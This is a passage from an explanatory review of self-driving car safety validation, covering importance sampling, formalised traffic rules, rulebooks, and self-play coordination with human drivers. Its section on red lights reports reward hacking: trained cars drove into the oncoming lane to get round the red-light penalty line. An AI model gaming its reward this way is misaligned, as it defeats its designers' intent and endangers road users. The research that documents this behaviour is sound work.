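"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" also argues that the public will expect automated cars to be about a thousand times safer than human drivers, and that demonstrating this would take some 30 billion miles of driving. Any change to the planning software could introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count would have to start again after every update. The type of driving matters too, since a company can accumulate miles quickly on empty roads, where they are weaker evidence of safety.

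Near misses and interventions by safety drivers are more frequent than crashes, so testers can measure them with much less driving. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near misses predict crashes well in the difficult rare cases, which matter most here.

### Making rare events common

Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more frequent in simulation to avoid billions of miles of driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the main statistical technique, importance sampling. Testers draw scenarios from a distribution in which rare events are more common than in real traffic, then weight the results to correct for the difference. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x in real traffic and Q(x) is its probability in the test, a crash in scenario x counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a crash.

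Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one drive in 100,000, and the car crashes in 1% of these cases. Ordinary simulation would produce about one crash every 10 million drives. If the testers make cut-ins happen on one drive in ten, they will see a crash about every 1,000 drives. They count each crash as 0.0001 of a crash, so the estimated rate is still one in 10 million, but they need only a ten-thousandth as many drives to estimate it.

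The correction works only if P(x) is accurate. If cut-ins are really ten times as common as the testers believe, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-part examination by an independent tester. The first part resembles a human driving test, with known situations at several levels of risk. The second uses importance sampling in simulated traffic to estimate the crash rate and find unanticipated failures. Both parts treat the car's software as a black box, so the same test works for a reactive network and a planner.

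The first part is necessary because dangerous situations do not always look unusual. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A tester who concentrated on unusual scenarios could miss the failures behind most crashes.

Other methods search directly for failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two of them on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulation, a vehicle cut in front of the truck while the testing software added errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. When the errors were random, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. By the 3/F formula, this shows only that the collision rate was probably below about 1 in 670.

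Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find harmful errors, produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, produced them in 3.1%. These percentages measure how good the methods are at finding failures, not how often the truck would crash on a road. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, while diffusion-based sampling found more varied failures, caused by errors that were much more likely to occur.

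Warner and colleagues also tried to separate the planner's mistakes from collisions that no planner could have prevented. They classified a collision as unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking at more than 7 m/s², the most the truck could manage. Diffusion-based sampling found nine collisions, four of which were unavoidable by this standard. On average, however, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so the truck might still have prevented some of those collisions by slowing down earlier.

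Searches of this kind can also find crashes that would never happen in real traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a system that looks up real crashes relevant to the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. This should make the simulated crashes more realistic, although the records include only kinds of crash that have already happened.

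Importance sampling is also harder for long drives in dense traffic. The correction P(x)/Q(x) is a product of factors, one for every action whose probability the testers changed, so a few runs with enormous weights can dominate the result. Liu and Feng report that many methods can therefore handle only short scenes with few moving road users. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) adds that some researchers publish failure rates without evidence that these reflect real-world outcomes.

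A simulator that has been accurate so far may also fail for the next policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one policy's real crash rate almost perfectly. Engineers then switch to a new policy, which very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old policy never behaved that way, so comparing its simulated and real crash rates could not test whether the simulator correctly predicts how people react to such behavior.

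## Traffic law: rules that a driver can break

For the 2017 Doom competition, the organizers disabled crouching to stop the bot Arnold from crouching constantly. A game engine can make an action impossible because it computes what happens next. A government can only punish drivers who drive through a red light, and sometimes it wants them to go through, for example when a police officer waves them on.

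In a Markov decision process, a game engine's rules are part of the transition function, so no action leads to a forbidden state. Traffic laws do not change the transition function, so a trained car will obey them only if its reward, its training examples or some other part of its design makes it do so. Winning a shooter game is therefore almost no evidence that an agent will obey the law, because a bot in the game has hardly any rules that it could break.

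One simulator can contain both rules that a car cannot break and rules that it can. When Sisask and colleagues began training cars on a map of Tartu, the cars took sharp bends at physically impossible speeds. The researchers limited the grip of the tyres, so a car that entered a bend too fast ran wide regardless of its network's output. They penalised cars for running red lights, but some cars found a way around the penalty.

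### Exceptions, places and police officers

The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* allows a British driver to cross a solid white centre line when necessary, if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at up to 10 mph. A self-driving car that never crossed the line would wait behind a broken-down truck until someone towed it away. The car must also distinguish a broken-down truck from one at the back of a queue, and the two can look identical in a single image.

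When traffic lights stop working, the law varies by place. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* tells British drivers to treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care. Under section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, drivers must stop first. If two drivers then enter at the same time, the one on the left generally yields, unless the other is on a road that ends there. A separate section, 21457, makes a flashing red light equivalent to a stop sign.

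American drivers must also stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. This signal is on a vehicle, so no map can show where it will appear. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a federal investigation and a recall in 2025 over how Waymo's driverless taxis behaved around stopped school buses.

### A stop sign in temporal logic

To check automatically whether a car has obeyed a law, engineers need to state the law precisely. Many use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "if". Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, worked from the German traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers. Their rule for stop signs is, in slightly simplified notation,

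G[ (passing line ∧ stop sign ∧ no working traffic light) ⇒ O( G_[0, 3 s] (line just ahead ∧ standing still) ) ].

The outer G means "at every moment", and O means "at some earlier moment". The inner G, with its time interval, means "throughout the next three seconds". So whenever a car passes the line at a stop sign, it must already have stood still just before the line for three seconds.

The formula also needs numerical definitions. Maierhofer and colleagues counted a line as just ahead if it was within 1 m, and a car as standing still if its speed was at most 0.1 m/s. A car that waits for three seconds half a metre from the line therefore complies, while one that waits for five seconds at 1.5 m and then drives on breaks the rule, although many police officers would probably not penalize the driver. The researchers chose the three seconds themselves, since the German sign only requires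 drivers to stop and give way.

They tested the formula on recordings of real traffic at two German intersections, where about 90% of vehicles complied. That figure overstates how often drivers obeyed stop signs, because most of the vehicles never came to one and so counted as compliant automatically. The 10% that failed must all come from the minority that came to a stop sign, so more than a fifth of those drivers broke the rule as written. Most of them rolled through slowly or stopped on or just beyond the line.

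The rule also requires memory, though a simple timer would be enough. A car waiting at an empty junction has the same view after one second as after three, so a reactive policy cannot time the wait.

Yellow lights need a different kind of definition. British drivers may continue through a yellow light if they are so close to the line that stopping might cause a collision. For the similar German rule, Maierhofer and colleagues required a car to stop if it could do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, stopping at that rate takes 24 m, ignoring reaction time, so a car 30 m away must stop and a car 20 m away may continue.

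### What resists formalization

Much of traffic law is deliberately vague. German law, for example, requires a "sufficient" following distance. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that researchers have made this requirement precise using court rulings and a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 108 km/h this gives 54 m, close to the 60 m in the earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety example. No such formula exists for the British offence of driving "without reasonable consideration for other road users".

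Formal rules also tend to cover only the easier cases. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a clear view of the intersection and left out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) formalizes rules for dual carriageways only. Manas and colleagues call it daunting to encode and maintain even one country's full traffic code.

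A correct formula can also fail when a computer applies it. *MakSafe* (2026) criticizes many earlier checkers for examining separate moments in time without modelling the continuous area of road that a vehicle occupies. If a checker samples positions ten times a second, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between samples. Two consecutive samples could fall on either side of the one-metre zone before a stop line, and the formula above would then never register that the car had passed the line. This is less likely at lower speeds because the sampled positions are closer together.

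Jian and colleagues tried using a language model to speed up the work. They split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and trained the model to identify the road situations each one applies to. It found about 95% of the correct labels, but about a quarter of the labels it assigned were wrong. It could save a legal expert time, but someone would still have to check its output.

### Rulebooks

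Even precise rules can conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, where 0 means full compliance. The score for a speed limit could be the time spent above it, and the score for harming people could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A car that has to break a rule can then break it as little as possible.

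A rulebook ranks the rules by priority. If the ranking is complete, the car compares two outcomes on the highest rule and moves down to the next only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. The table adapts one of Censi and colleagues' examples to the broken-down truck, and a 1 means that the rule is violated.

| Option | Collision | Stays blocked | Crosses the line | Passes too close |
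|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line, road clear | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the line, car coming | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the rules ranked from left to right, the car squeezes past the truck. If the last two rules swap places, it crosses the line when the road is clear. If a car is coming and the truck leaves no room to pass, it waits. Censi and colleagues let designers leave some pairs of rules unranked, so a basic rulebook can apply everywhere and each region can add its own rules and priorities.

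A strict ranking allows no trade-offs, so if the top rule concerns the probability of a collision, any reduction in that probability, however small, justifies breaking every rule below it. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) is an attempt to adapt the method to uncertain outcomes.

The ranking can also be ethically contentious. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car cannot stop in time and must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. They give avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. The same ranking would make the car accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a minor one that would be its own fault.

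A single ranking of rules may not suit every road. *ScenicRules* (2026) reorders groups of rules to suit the driving context because, for example, hesitation at a busy intersection can confuse other drivers. Someone then has to decide which ranking applies in each context.

### How well current systems obey

In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) complain that developers typically leave traffic rules implicit and scattered through the software. The researchers want an explicit, central set of rules and formal methods to ensure that the car follows them.

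*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) measured how often simulated cars obey 34 kinds of traffic sign. A run counted as a success only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Standard planners succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of runs. CaRL, the reinforcement learner that Jaeger and colleagues trained, reached its destination in 73.7% of runs, more than any other standard planner, but had the lowest success rate among them.

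These planners received no information about the signs, and in some tests the forbidden road was the shortest way to the goal. Their low scores therefore show only that skilful planners don't automatically drive lawfully, and networks may still be able to learn to do so. When Smirnova and colleagues gave one of the planners, PlanT-2, information about signs and trained it on examples of lawful driving, its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. In a smaller test, hiding which sign was which cut its success rate from 72.8% to 15.4%, which shows that it was using the signs. The researchers also gave PlanT-2 a stored record of the sign currently in force, because a speed limit still applies after the sign is out of view.

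Physical cars make similar mistakes. Jian and colleagues monitored 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese national competition, where real cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic. 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crosswalks. The organizers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures don't show how often the systems would break the law in ordinary traffic.

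### What self-play taught the cars of Tartu

Sisask and colleagues' study, from August 2026, is a good test of whether a car can learn traffic rules without being taught them, because the reward left most of the rules out. The map had 436 km of lanes. In each training episode, 32 vehicles, ranging from bicycles to buses, shared a 200 m by 200 m area with parked vehicles and with pedestrians who followed fixed paths. One network controlled all 32. It received the exact positions and speeds of the nearest objects, including any behind walls or vans.

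A car earned 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached along its route. It lost points for hitting another vehicle or the edge of the road, crossing a red light's stop line, and accelerating or turning harshly. It also earned smaller rewards for moving, staying near the centre of its lane and pointing the right way. The reward did not cover stop signs, right of way, crosswalks or turning lanes.

The researchers trained two networks and tested the rules on the reactive one, which used only the current state. They built test scenarios on the Tartu map and judged the results by hand.

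| Situation | Scenarios | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| Car starts in the wrong lane for its turn | 128 | Turned from the correct lane in 127 |
| Two cars meet, one of them behind a stop line | 63 | Never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
| Pedestrian waits at a crosswalk | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walks across | 64 | Stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, drove across in front in 15% |

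The cars probably learned to use the correct lane because turning across a neighbouring lane risks a collision. The software also generated waypoints from a graph that contained only legal connections between lanes, so the route led cars toward lawful turns. The cars still changed lanes too late before left turns, only one to three seconds ahead.

At stop lines, the collision penalty gave both drivers a reason to avoid a crash but no reason to let the one on the main road go first. The same network drove both cars, so any shared habit for deciding who went first would work. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 scenarios. The lines were in the network's input, but it had apparently never learned to use them, unlike the retrained PlanT-2, which had learned to use its signs.

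At crosswalks, too, a driver can avoid harm and still break the law. The Highway Code advises British drivers to give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing and requires them to give way to anyone already on it. The network had no incentive to avoid making pedestrians wait. It did have an incentive to avoid hitting them, probably because its input didn't distinguish people from vehicles, so a pedestrian resembled a very small vehicle. Passing behind someone who is walking across avoids a collision without having to stop.

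### Going around a red light

The cars did lose points for running red lights, but some avoided the penalty through reward hacking, which means earning the reward as written while defeating its purpose. The simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars that crossed it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars swerved into that lane, drove around the line and entered the junction on red. This is more dangerous than running the light in the correct lane, but it avoided the penalty.

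The reward only slightly discouraged driving the wrong way. At the highest weights, which the researchers used for testing, the penalty was 1 point for crossing a red line and about 0.025 points for each tenth of a second spent pointing the wrong way along a lane. Two seconds in the oncoming lane would therefore have brought a penalty of at most about 0.5 points.

The training gave the cars little other incentive to obey traffic lights. Each light started in a random state and changed at random times, so a green light probably didn't guarantee that crossing traffic had a red one. On a real road, obeying the lights protects a driver from collisions even if no police officer is watching.

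Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations from tests in the CARLA simulator and attributed about 16% to reward hacking. The other 84% occurred because training and CARLA defined a violation differently. In training, a car broke the rule if any part of it touched a red line. In CARLA, a car could also break it by crossing the line legally and not getting fully into the junction before the light turned red.

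Stop signs in CARLA were also a problem because the Tartu map did not distinguish them from give-way signs. The researchers treated them all as give-way signs, since these are much more common in the city. Of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, 62% occurred when the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the car stopped for other traffic but in the wrong place. The remaining 14% were dangerous. The network had partly learned to yield at stop signs, but the map did not indicate that it also had to stop when the junction was empty.

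### Remedies and their costs

Longer training and larger networks may help. The Gigaflow policy committed almost no red-light violations in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its reward for traffic lights was very similar to theirs. Its network was about ten times as large as theirs and had far more training. But if two behaviours earn the same reward, more training does not teach the network to choose the lawful one, and it may make the network better at finding loopholes.

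A designer could instead turn the law into an engine rule during training, so that a car could not cross the line at a red light. But the car might then learn that accelerating toward a red light is harmless, because the simulator would always stop it.

Sisask and colleagues propose more specific penalties, such as one for driving through a junction on red by any route and another for passing a waiting pedestrian. Each new penalty needs a weight and a precise definition, and may contain another loophole. The researchers have not found a general way to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line.

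Under one possible definition, from Maierhofer and colleagues' rules, a car fails to give way if, for example, it enters the other vehicle's path less than 15 m ahead of it and that vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² or more. As a training penalty, this could fail in traffic like Tartu's. If cars on the main road had learned to slow down from 20 m away, a car on the side road could keep pulling out in front of them without triggering the penalty.

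Another remedy is to add recordings of human driving. These contain examples of yielding, so nobody has to define it, but they also include drivers rolling through stop signs.

A separate rule checker leaves the network unchanged but rejects or changes any plan that breaks a rule before the car carries it out. Smirnova and colleagues tested something similar by imposing constraints such as braking hard before a stop line. CaRL's success rate rose from 2.9% to 80.0% without retraining, and its collision rate fell from 21.0% to 13.0%. However, the constraints had direct access to the rule being tested, whereas a real car would have to recognize the sign and work out which rule applied.

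Obeying a rule can also leave a car unable to finish its trip. The retrained PlanT-2 violated signs in only 3.4% of runs, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign and never reached its destination. In some of those runs, it crashed or left the road while attempting the longer, legal route.

A checker also needs the exceptions to the rules. With the rule about solid lines but not the exception for stationary vehicles, it would reject every path across the line and leave the car behind the broken-down truck. Manas and colleagues describe systems that store exceptions in layers above the basic rule and record why the car used one. Somebody has to write those layers for each country and update them when the law changes. Even a complete set of rules and exceptions might not be enough at a four-way stop, where human drivers expect one another to edge forward and a car that never did could wait indefinitely.

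## Other road users: opponents in a game, partners on a road

Driving requires coordination with other road users, which a deathmatch hardly tests because everyone else in it is an opponent. A car that waits forever at a four-way stop, for example, may break no law, but it has failed to coordinate with the other drivers. The difference matters most for self-play, since an agent trained with copies of its own network can be well prepared for an unknown opponent but still coordinate badly with an unknown partner.

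### Why self-play works against an opponent

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) explains why self-play suits two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and every equilibrium strategy in such a game gives its player the best possible worst-case outcome.

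In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option with a one-in-three chance. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, so nobody can exploit them, but they also cannot exploit someone who always picks rock. An agent could learn this strategy by playing copies of itself, without knowing anything about people. Real networks only approximate such a strategy, which is why two professional testers could find a weakness in a fixed pair of Quake agents.

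The guarantee also fails with more than two sides. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each name one of the others. If two of them name each other, they gain 1 point each and the third loses 2. Otherwise nobody scores. If Ann and Bob name each other and Carol names Ann, none of them can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Carol name each other instead, Ann loses 2 points with the same choice.

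A deathmatch has many players, and the 2016 Doom scoring was not zero-sum, because a kill earned a point and the victim lost none. Two bots could have taken turns shooting each other and both outscored the other players. In practice, bots treat one another as targets, so self-play still produces strong agents, though without the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games.

### Who yields at a narrow gap

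Now suppose two cars approach a gap between parked vehicles from opposite directions, and only one fits through at a time. Each driver can go or yield. The table gives invented payoffs, with car A's first.

| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
| Car A yields | −1, 0 | −5, −5 |

A car that yields loses a little time, two cars that yield to each other lose more, and a crash is terrible for both. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021) describes the same trade-off in simulated traffic, where yielding delays a car but avoids a crash that would end its run.

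The game has two equilibria in which one car goes and the other yields. Drivers need a convention to choose between them, such as letting the car heading uphill go first. Letting the downhill car go first would work equally well. Under either rule, each driver loses 0.5 points on average if everyone follows it.

Suppose a network trained with copies of itself learns the rule "uphill first" and then moves to a town where drivers follow "downhill first". When the network's car is heading uphill, both cars go and crash. When it is heading downhill, both wait. Its average payoff falls to −52.5, even though its training score was the highest possible. This could not happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where strategies from different equilibria work equally well against each other.

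Drivers with no convention have a third equilibrium, in which each goes with probability 5/104, or about 4.8%. They wait in most meetings, lose 4.8 points each on average, and still crash about once in 430 meetings.

Lerer and Peysakhovich produced this kind of mismatch in a simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent that did well with its training partners did badly in a group that drove on the other side.

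The researchers then gave the learner 20 observed actions from the group it was about to join, two from each member, and rewarded it during self-play for matching them. This was enough for it to learn which side of the road the group drove on. An agent that learned from the 20 actions by imitation alone drove badly, because it had not learned to drive through self-play.

Self-play can also settle on a convention that is worse for everyone. In another of their games, two agents could collect plants for 1 point each or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Ordinary self-play never learned to hunt the stag, because hunting wastes time until the partner has learned it too. When the learner was given observations of agents that hunted, it often reached the better outcome.

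Agents can develop road rules that nobody designed. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained agents only to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. The agents learned seven social behaviours, including obeying traffic signals and following lanes, and the researchers found that noisy perception and dense traffic were crucial to this. But emergent rules may differ from local ones. The simulated cars that Sisask and colleagues trained for Tartu avoided collisions at stop lines, although the car with priority gave way more often than not.

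### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied the same division of labour to realistic roads in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of nine-second traffic scenes. They first trained a small imitation network, the anchor, on the human-driven recording vehicle in 200 of these scenes, 30 minutes of driving in total. They then froze the anchor and trained a separate policy by self-play.

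The policy earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. It also paid a penalty for departing from the anchor. If τ(a | o) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a after observation o, and π(a | o) is the policy's, training minimizes

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × average of Σ_a τ(a | o) ln[ τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they agree and about 1.76 if the anchor would brake with a probability of 90% and the policy with 10%. The researchers set λ to 0.075, so a policy could still depart from the anchor where the reward justified it. They averaged the penalty over situations the policy got into during self-play, many of which were not in the recordings.

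This freedom was necessary because the anchor drove poorly. Against replayed traffic, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, while the finished policy did so in 97%. Training covered 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes. The policy controlled one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving toward it. The comparison model, SMART, learned by imitation from the full Waymo training set, with an extra stage of closed-loop training.

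| Training | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and sixty times as much data did not reduce them further. The remaining collisions were also milder, with the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the anchored policy left the road more often, so its share of clean arrivals barely changed.

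It is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning human conventions. Discounted rewards encourage a policy to arrive early, and the policy without an anchor averaged 3.8 seconds per trip, compared with 6.4 seconds for the anchored one. Slower driving would probably prevent some crashes under any convention. Collisions between copies of the same policy also fell, from 1.0% to 0.2%, even though copies already share a convention, so the human data evidently made the policy more careful in general as well as more compatible with people.

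The thirty-minute figure also leaves out some human data, the 50,000 recordings that supplied the road layouts, starting positions and goals for the self-play scenes. With only ten such scenes, the anchored policy caused collisions in 14% of tests. Collecting this information still takes effort, though much less than collecting driving demonstrations.

Cornelisse and colleagues then picked the 200 scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed the most other paths. The at-fault rate rose to 2.6% for the policy anchored with 30 minutes of human data and to 4.9% for self-play alone. The imitation model, SMART, had a rate of 2.7%, so the anchored policy's clear advantage over imitation almost disappeared in the scenes that demand the most coordination.

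### Replayed people do not respond

The main weakness of these tests is that recorded drivers cannot react. A recorded driver may run into the back of the test car when it slows down, which is why the researchers counted at-fault collisions separately. A real driver would often have braked, so the test can be too harsh. It can also be too lenient, because a recorded driver never swerves in surprise when the test car does something odd.

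If a simulation replays a recorded driver who went first through a narrow gap, that driver will go first again whatever the car being tested does. The test can show whether the car yields, but not whether the two could have worked out who should go first by slowing, edging forward or stopping.

A policy can also overfit to replayed traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents directly against replays, the agents caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of replay tests, a lower rate than any anchored policy. The rate was 0.8% to 1.2% when the agents drove among copies of themselves, which react, unlike replayed traffic. Low collision rates against recordings are therefore weak evidence that a policy can negotiate with other drivers.

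*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to build simulated drivers that react. Its reference model has about 3.2 million parameters and takes everyone in the scene as input. The driving policy has about 65,000 parameters, takes only its own surroundings as input and has no memory. *SPACER* penalized the policy for choosing actions that were unlikely under the reference model, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues penalized a policy for neglecting actions that were likely under the anchor. The policy in *SPACER* also received a reward for each action, proportional to the logarithm of that action's probability under the reference model.

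On Waymo's realism score, which compares simulated movements with recorded ones, the policy scored 0.741. Self-play alone scored 0.710, self-play with a simpler imitation anchor scored 0.716, and the best imitation model scored 0.766. The reference did not have to be very good, since one with 0.3 million parameters scored only 0.64 but still produced a policy that scored 0.73.

A high realism score does not guarantee safety. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, SMART scored higher for realism than the anchored policy, although it caused more than twice as many collisions in ordinary scenes. The score can also penalize sensible behaviour. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a simulated car stayed on the road but received a low map score because it drove straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a parking lot.

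They also used their simulated drivers to test 38 driving planners. The planners' scores matched their replay scores less closely than when a leading imitation model controlled the traffic. The researchers take this as a sign that their drivers react more. That is plausible, but unrealistic reactions would also change the scores.

### The same policy in eight kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested how self-play policies cope with unfamiliar drivers, using 1,000 highly interactive Waymo scenes and eight kinds of traffic. A policy trained by self-play with a simple reward caused collisions in 0.5% of scenes when the other drivers were copies of itself. The rate was 4.0% with rule-based drivers that follow their lane and keep a safe gap, 4.6% with drivers controlled by SMART, and 21.2% with replayed human drivers.

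The policy had eight times as many collisions among polite, rule-based drivers as among copies of itself, which is strong evidence that it had adapted to those copies. Over 100 billion training steps, its collision rate among copies stayed near zero, while its rate among rule-based drivers remained about ten times higher and did not steadily improve.

The 21.2% is harder to interpret because part of it comes from replayed drivers not reacting. It is also far above the 2.1% that Cornelisse and colleagues reported for self-play alone. The scenes Cornelisse and colleagues used were mostly easier, but Distelzweig and colleagues found a rate of 9.5% even in randomly chosen scenes. They also counted any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the car's fault, which may explain some of the difference.

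### Three kinds of unpredictability

When people call human drivers unpredictable, they can mean that the drivers act at random, that they are hostile, or that they are behaving reasonably in a way the car has not encountered before. The car needs to respond differently in each case.

A distracted driver who brakes for no visible reason is behaving almost randomly. A self-driving car has no intention to infer, so it can only estimate how often such braking happens and leave enough room. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) reports that a car stopping suddenly in front was the most common cause of collisions for its merging policies. In one case, the car controlled by the policy stopped in time, but the vehicle behind hit it.

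A hostile driver might brake on purpose to provoke a crash. A car can treat such a driver like an opponent in a zero-sum game and prepare for the worst he could do. His signals of intent are unreliable because he has a reason to fake them. In a shooter, a player also benefits from being unpredictable. On a road this is nearly always a mistake, because most other drivers are trying to avoid the car and need to know where it is going. A car that treated every driver as hostile would never enter a narrow gap.

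Reading intent helps most with reasonable but unfamiliar drivers. In the yielding game, car A should go only if the probability that car B will go is below 4.8%. Suppose A initially considers B equally likely to yield or go, and that drivers slow down early 80% of the time when they intend to yield and 10% of the time when they intend to go. If B slows early, the odds that it is yielding rise to 8 to 1, but there is still an 11% chance that it will go, so A should wait. If B then flashes its headlights, and this is an equally strong and independent sign of yielding, the odds rise to 64 to 1. The chance that B will go is then about 1.5%, so A can go.

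In some places, flashing headlights mean "I am coming through". A car that had learned to read them as an offer to give way would become more confident just as the danger increased. The car needs to know the local convention, which more computation cannot supply. It also needs to remember that the other vehicle slowed earlier if this is no longer visible when the headlights flash.

### When the car changes what it predicts

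A common way to plan in traffic is to forecast where everyone else will go and then find a path around them. This treats the forecast as fixed, when other drivers may be deciding what to do by watching the car. The planner should replace

P(others' movements | the past)

with

P(others' movements | the past, the car's own plan).

Suppose a car needs a 20 m gap to merge, and all the gaps in the next lane are 15 m. If everyone holds their speed, no gap will be large enough. A human driver signals and moves toward the line, and someone usually drops back. A planner whose forecast assumes that other drivers won't react to its car would keep waiting.

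Distelzweig and colleagues found signs of this problem in a planner that combines handwritten rules with a self-play policy. When the rules found no acceptable path, the planner took the policy's eight most likely actions and simulated each against a fixed forecast of the other vehicles that left out their reactions. Simulating even a tenth of a second ahead improved the results sharply. Beyond one second, the results got worse in interactive scenes and levelled off in ordinary ones. The researchers attribute the decline to excessive caution, because a longer simulation assumed for longer that nobody would make room.

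Assuming that others will always make room is dangerous too. In one simulation in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, a car cuts in, another keeps to its path, and they crash.

Recordings can be misleading about how people react. Suppose they show that when a driver moved into a gap, the driver behind slowed down 95% of the time. Many of those drivers may have moved only because they had already seen the other slow. If a car moved without waiting for this sign, people might slow only 60% of the time (both numbers are invented). To learn how its own action affects other drivers, the car needs experience in which that action varied while the situation stayed the same. It can also edge forward slightly and check the response before moving into the gap.

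Simulation can provide such experience, but only if the simulated people react realistically. *ReactSim-Bench* tests whether they do in 2,636 scenarios where the automated car acts differently from the recorded car.

In self-play, a policy learns how other cars react to it without a separate forecast. It learns to edge forward if doing so makes other cars brake during training, and to wait if edging forward leads to crashes. But copies of the policy drive those other cars, so what it learns about their reactions is part of the convention it has developed with them.

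### Can varied copies stand in for people?

One reply is that the copies in self-play need not all drive alike. In Gigaflow, each simulated driver had randomly chosen reward weights, so the network practised among both cautious and aggressive drivers. If the range of driving styles is wide enough, human drivers may fall within it, and the policy would not need human data to cope with them.

In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with varied reward weights for 100 billion steps and tested it in Distelzweig and colleagues' interactive scenes. It caused collisions in 3.8% of tests across the eight kinds of traffic, compared with an average of about 6.1% for the simple self-play policy. This is some evidence that variety helps, but the rewards also differed in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

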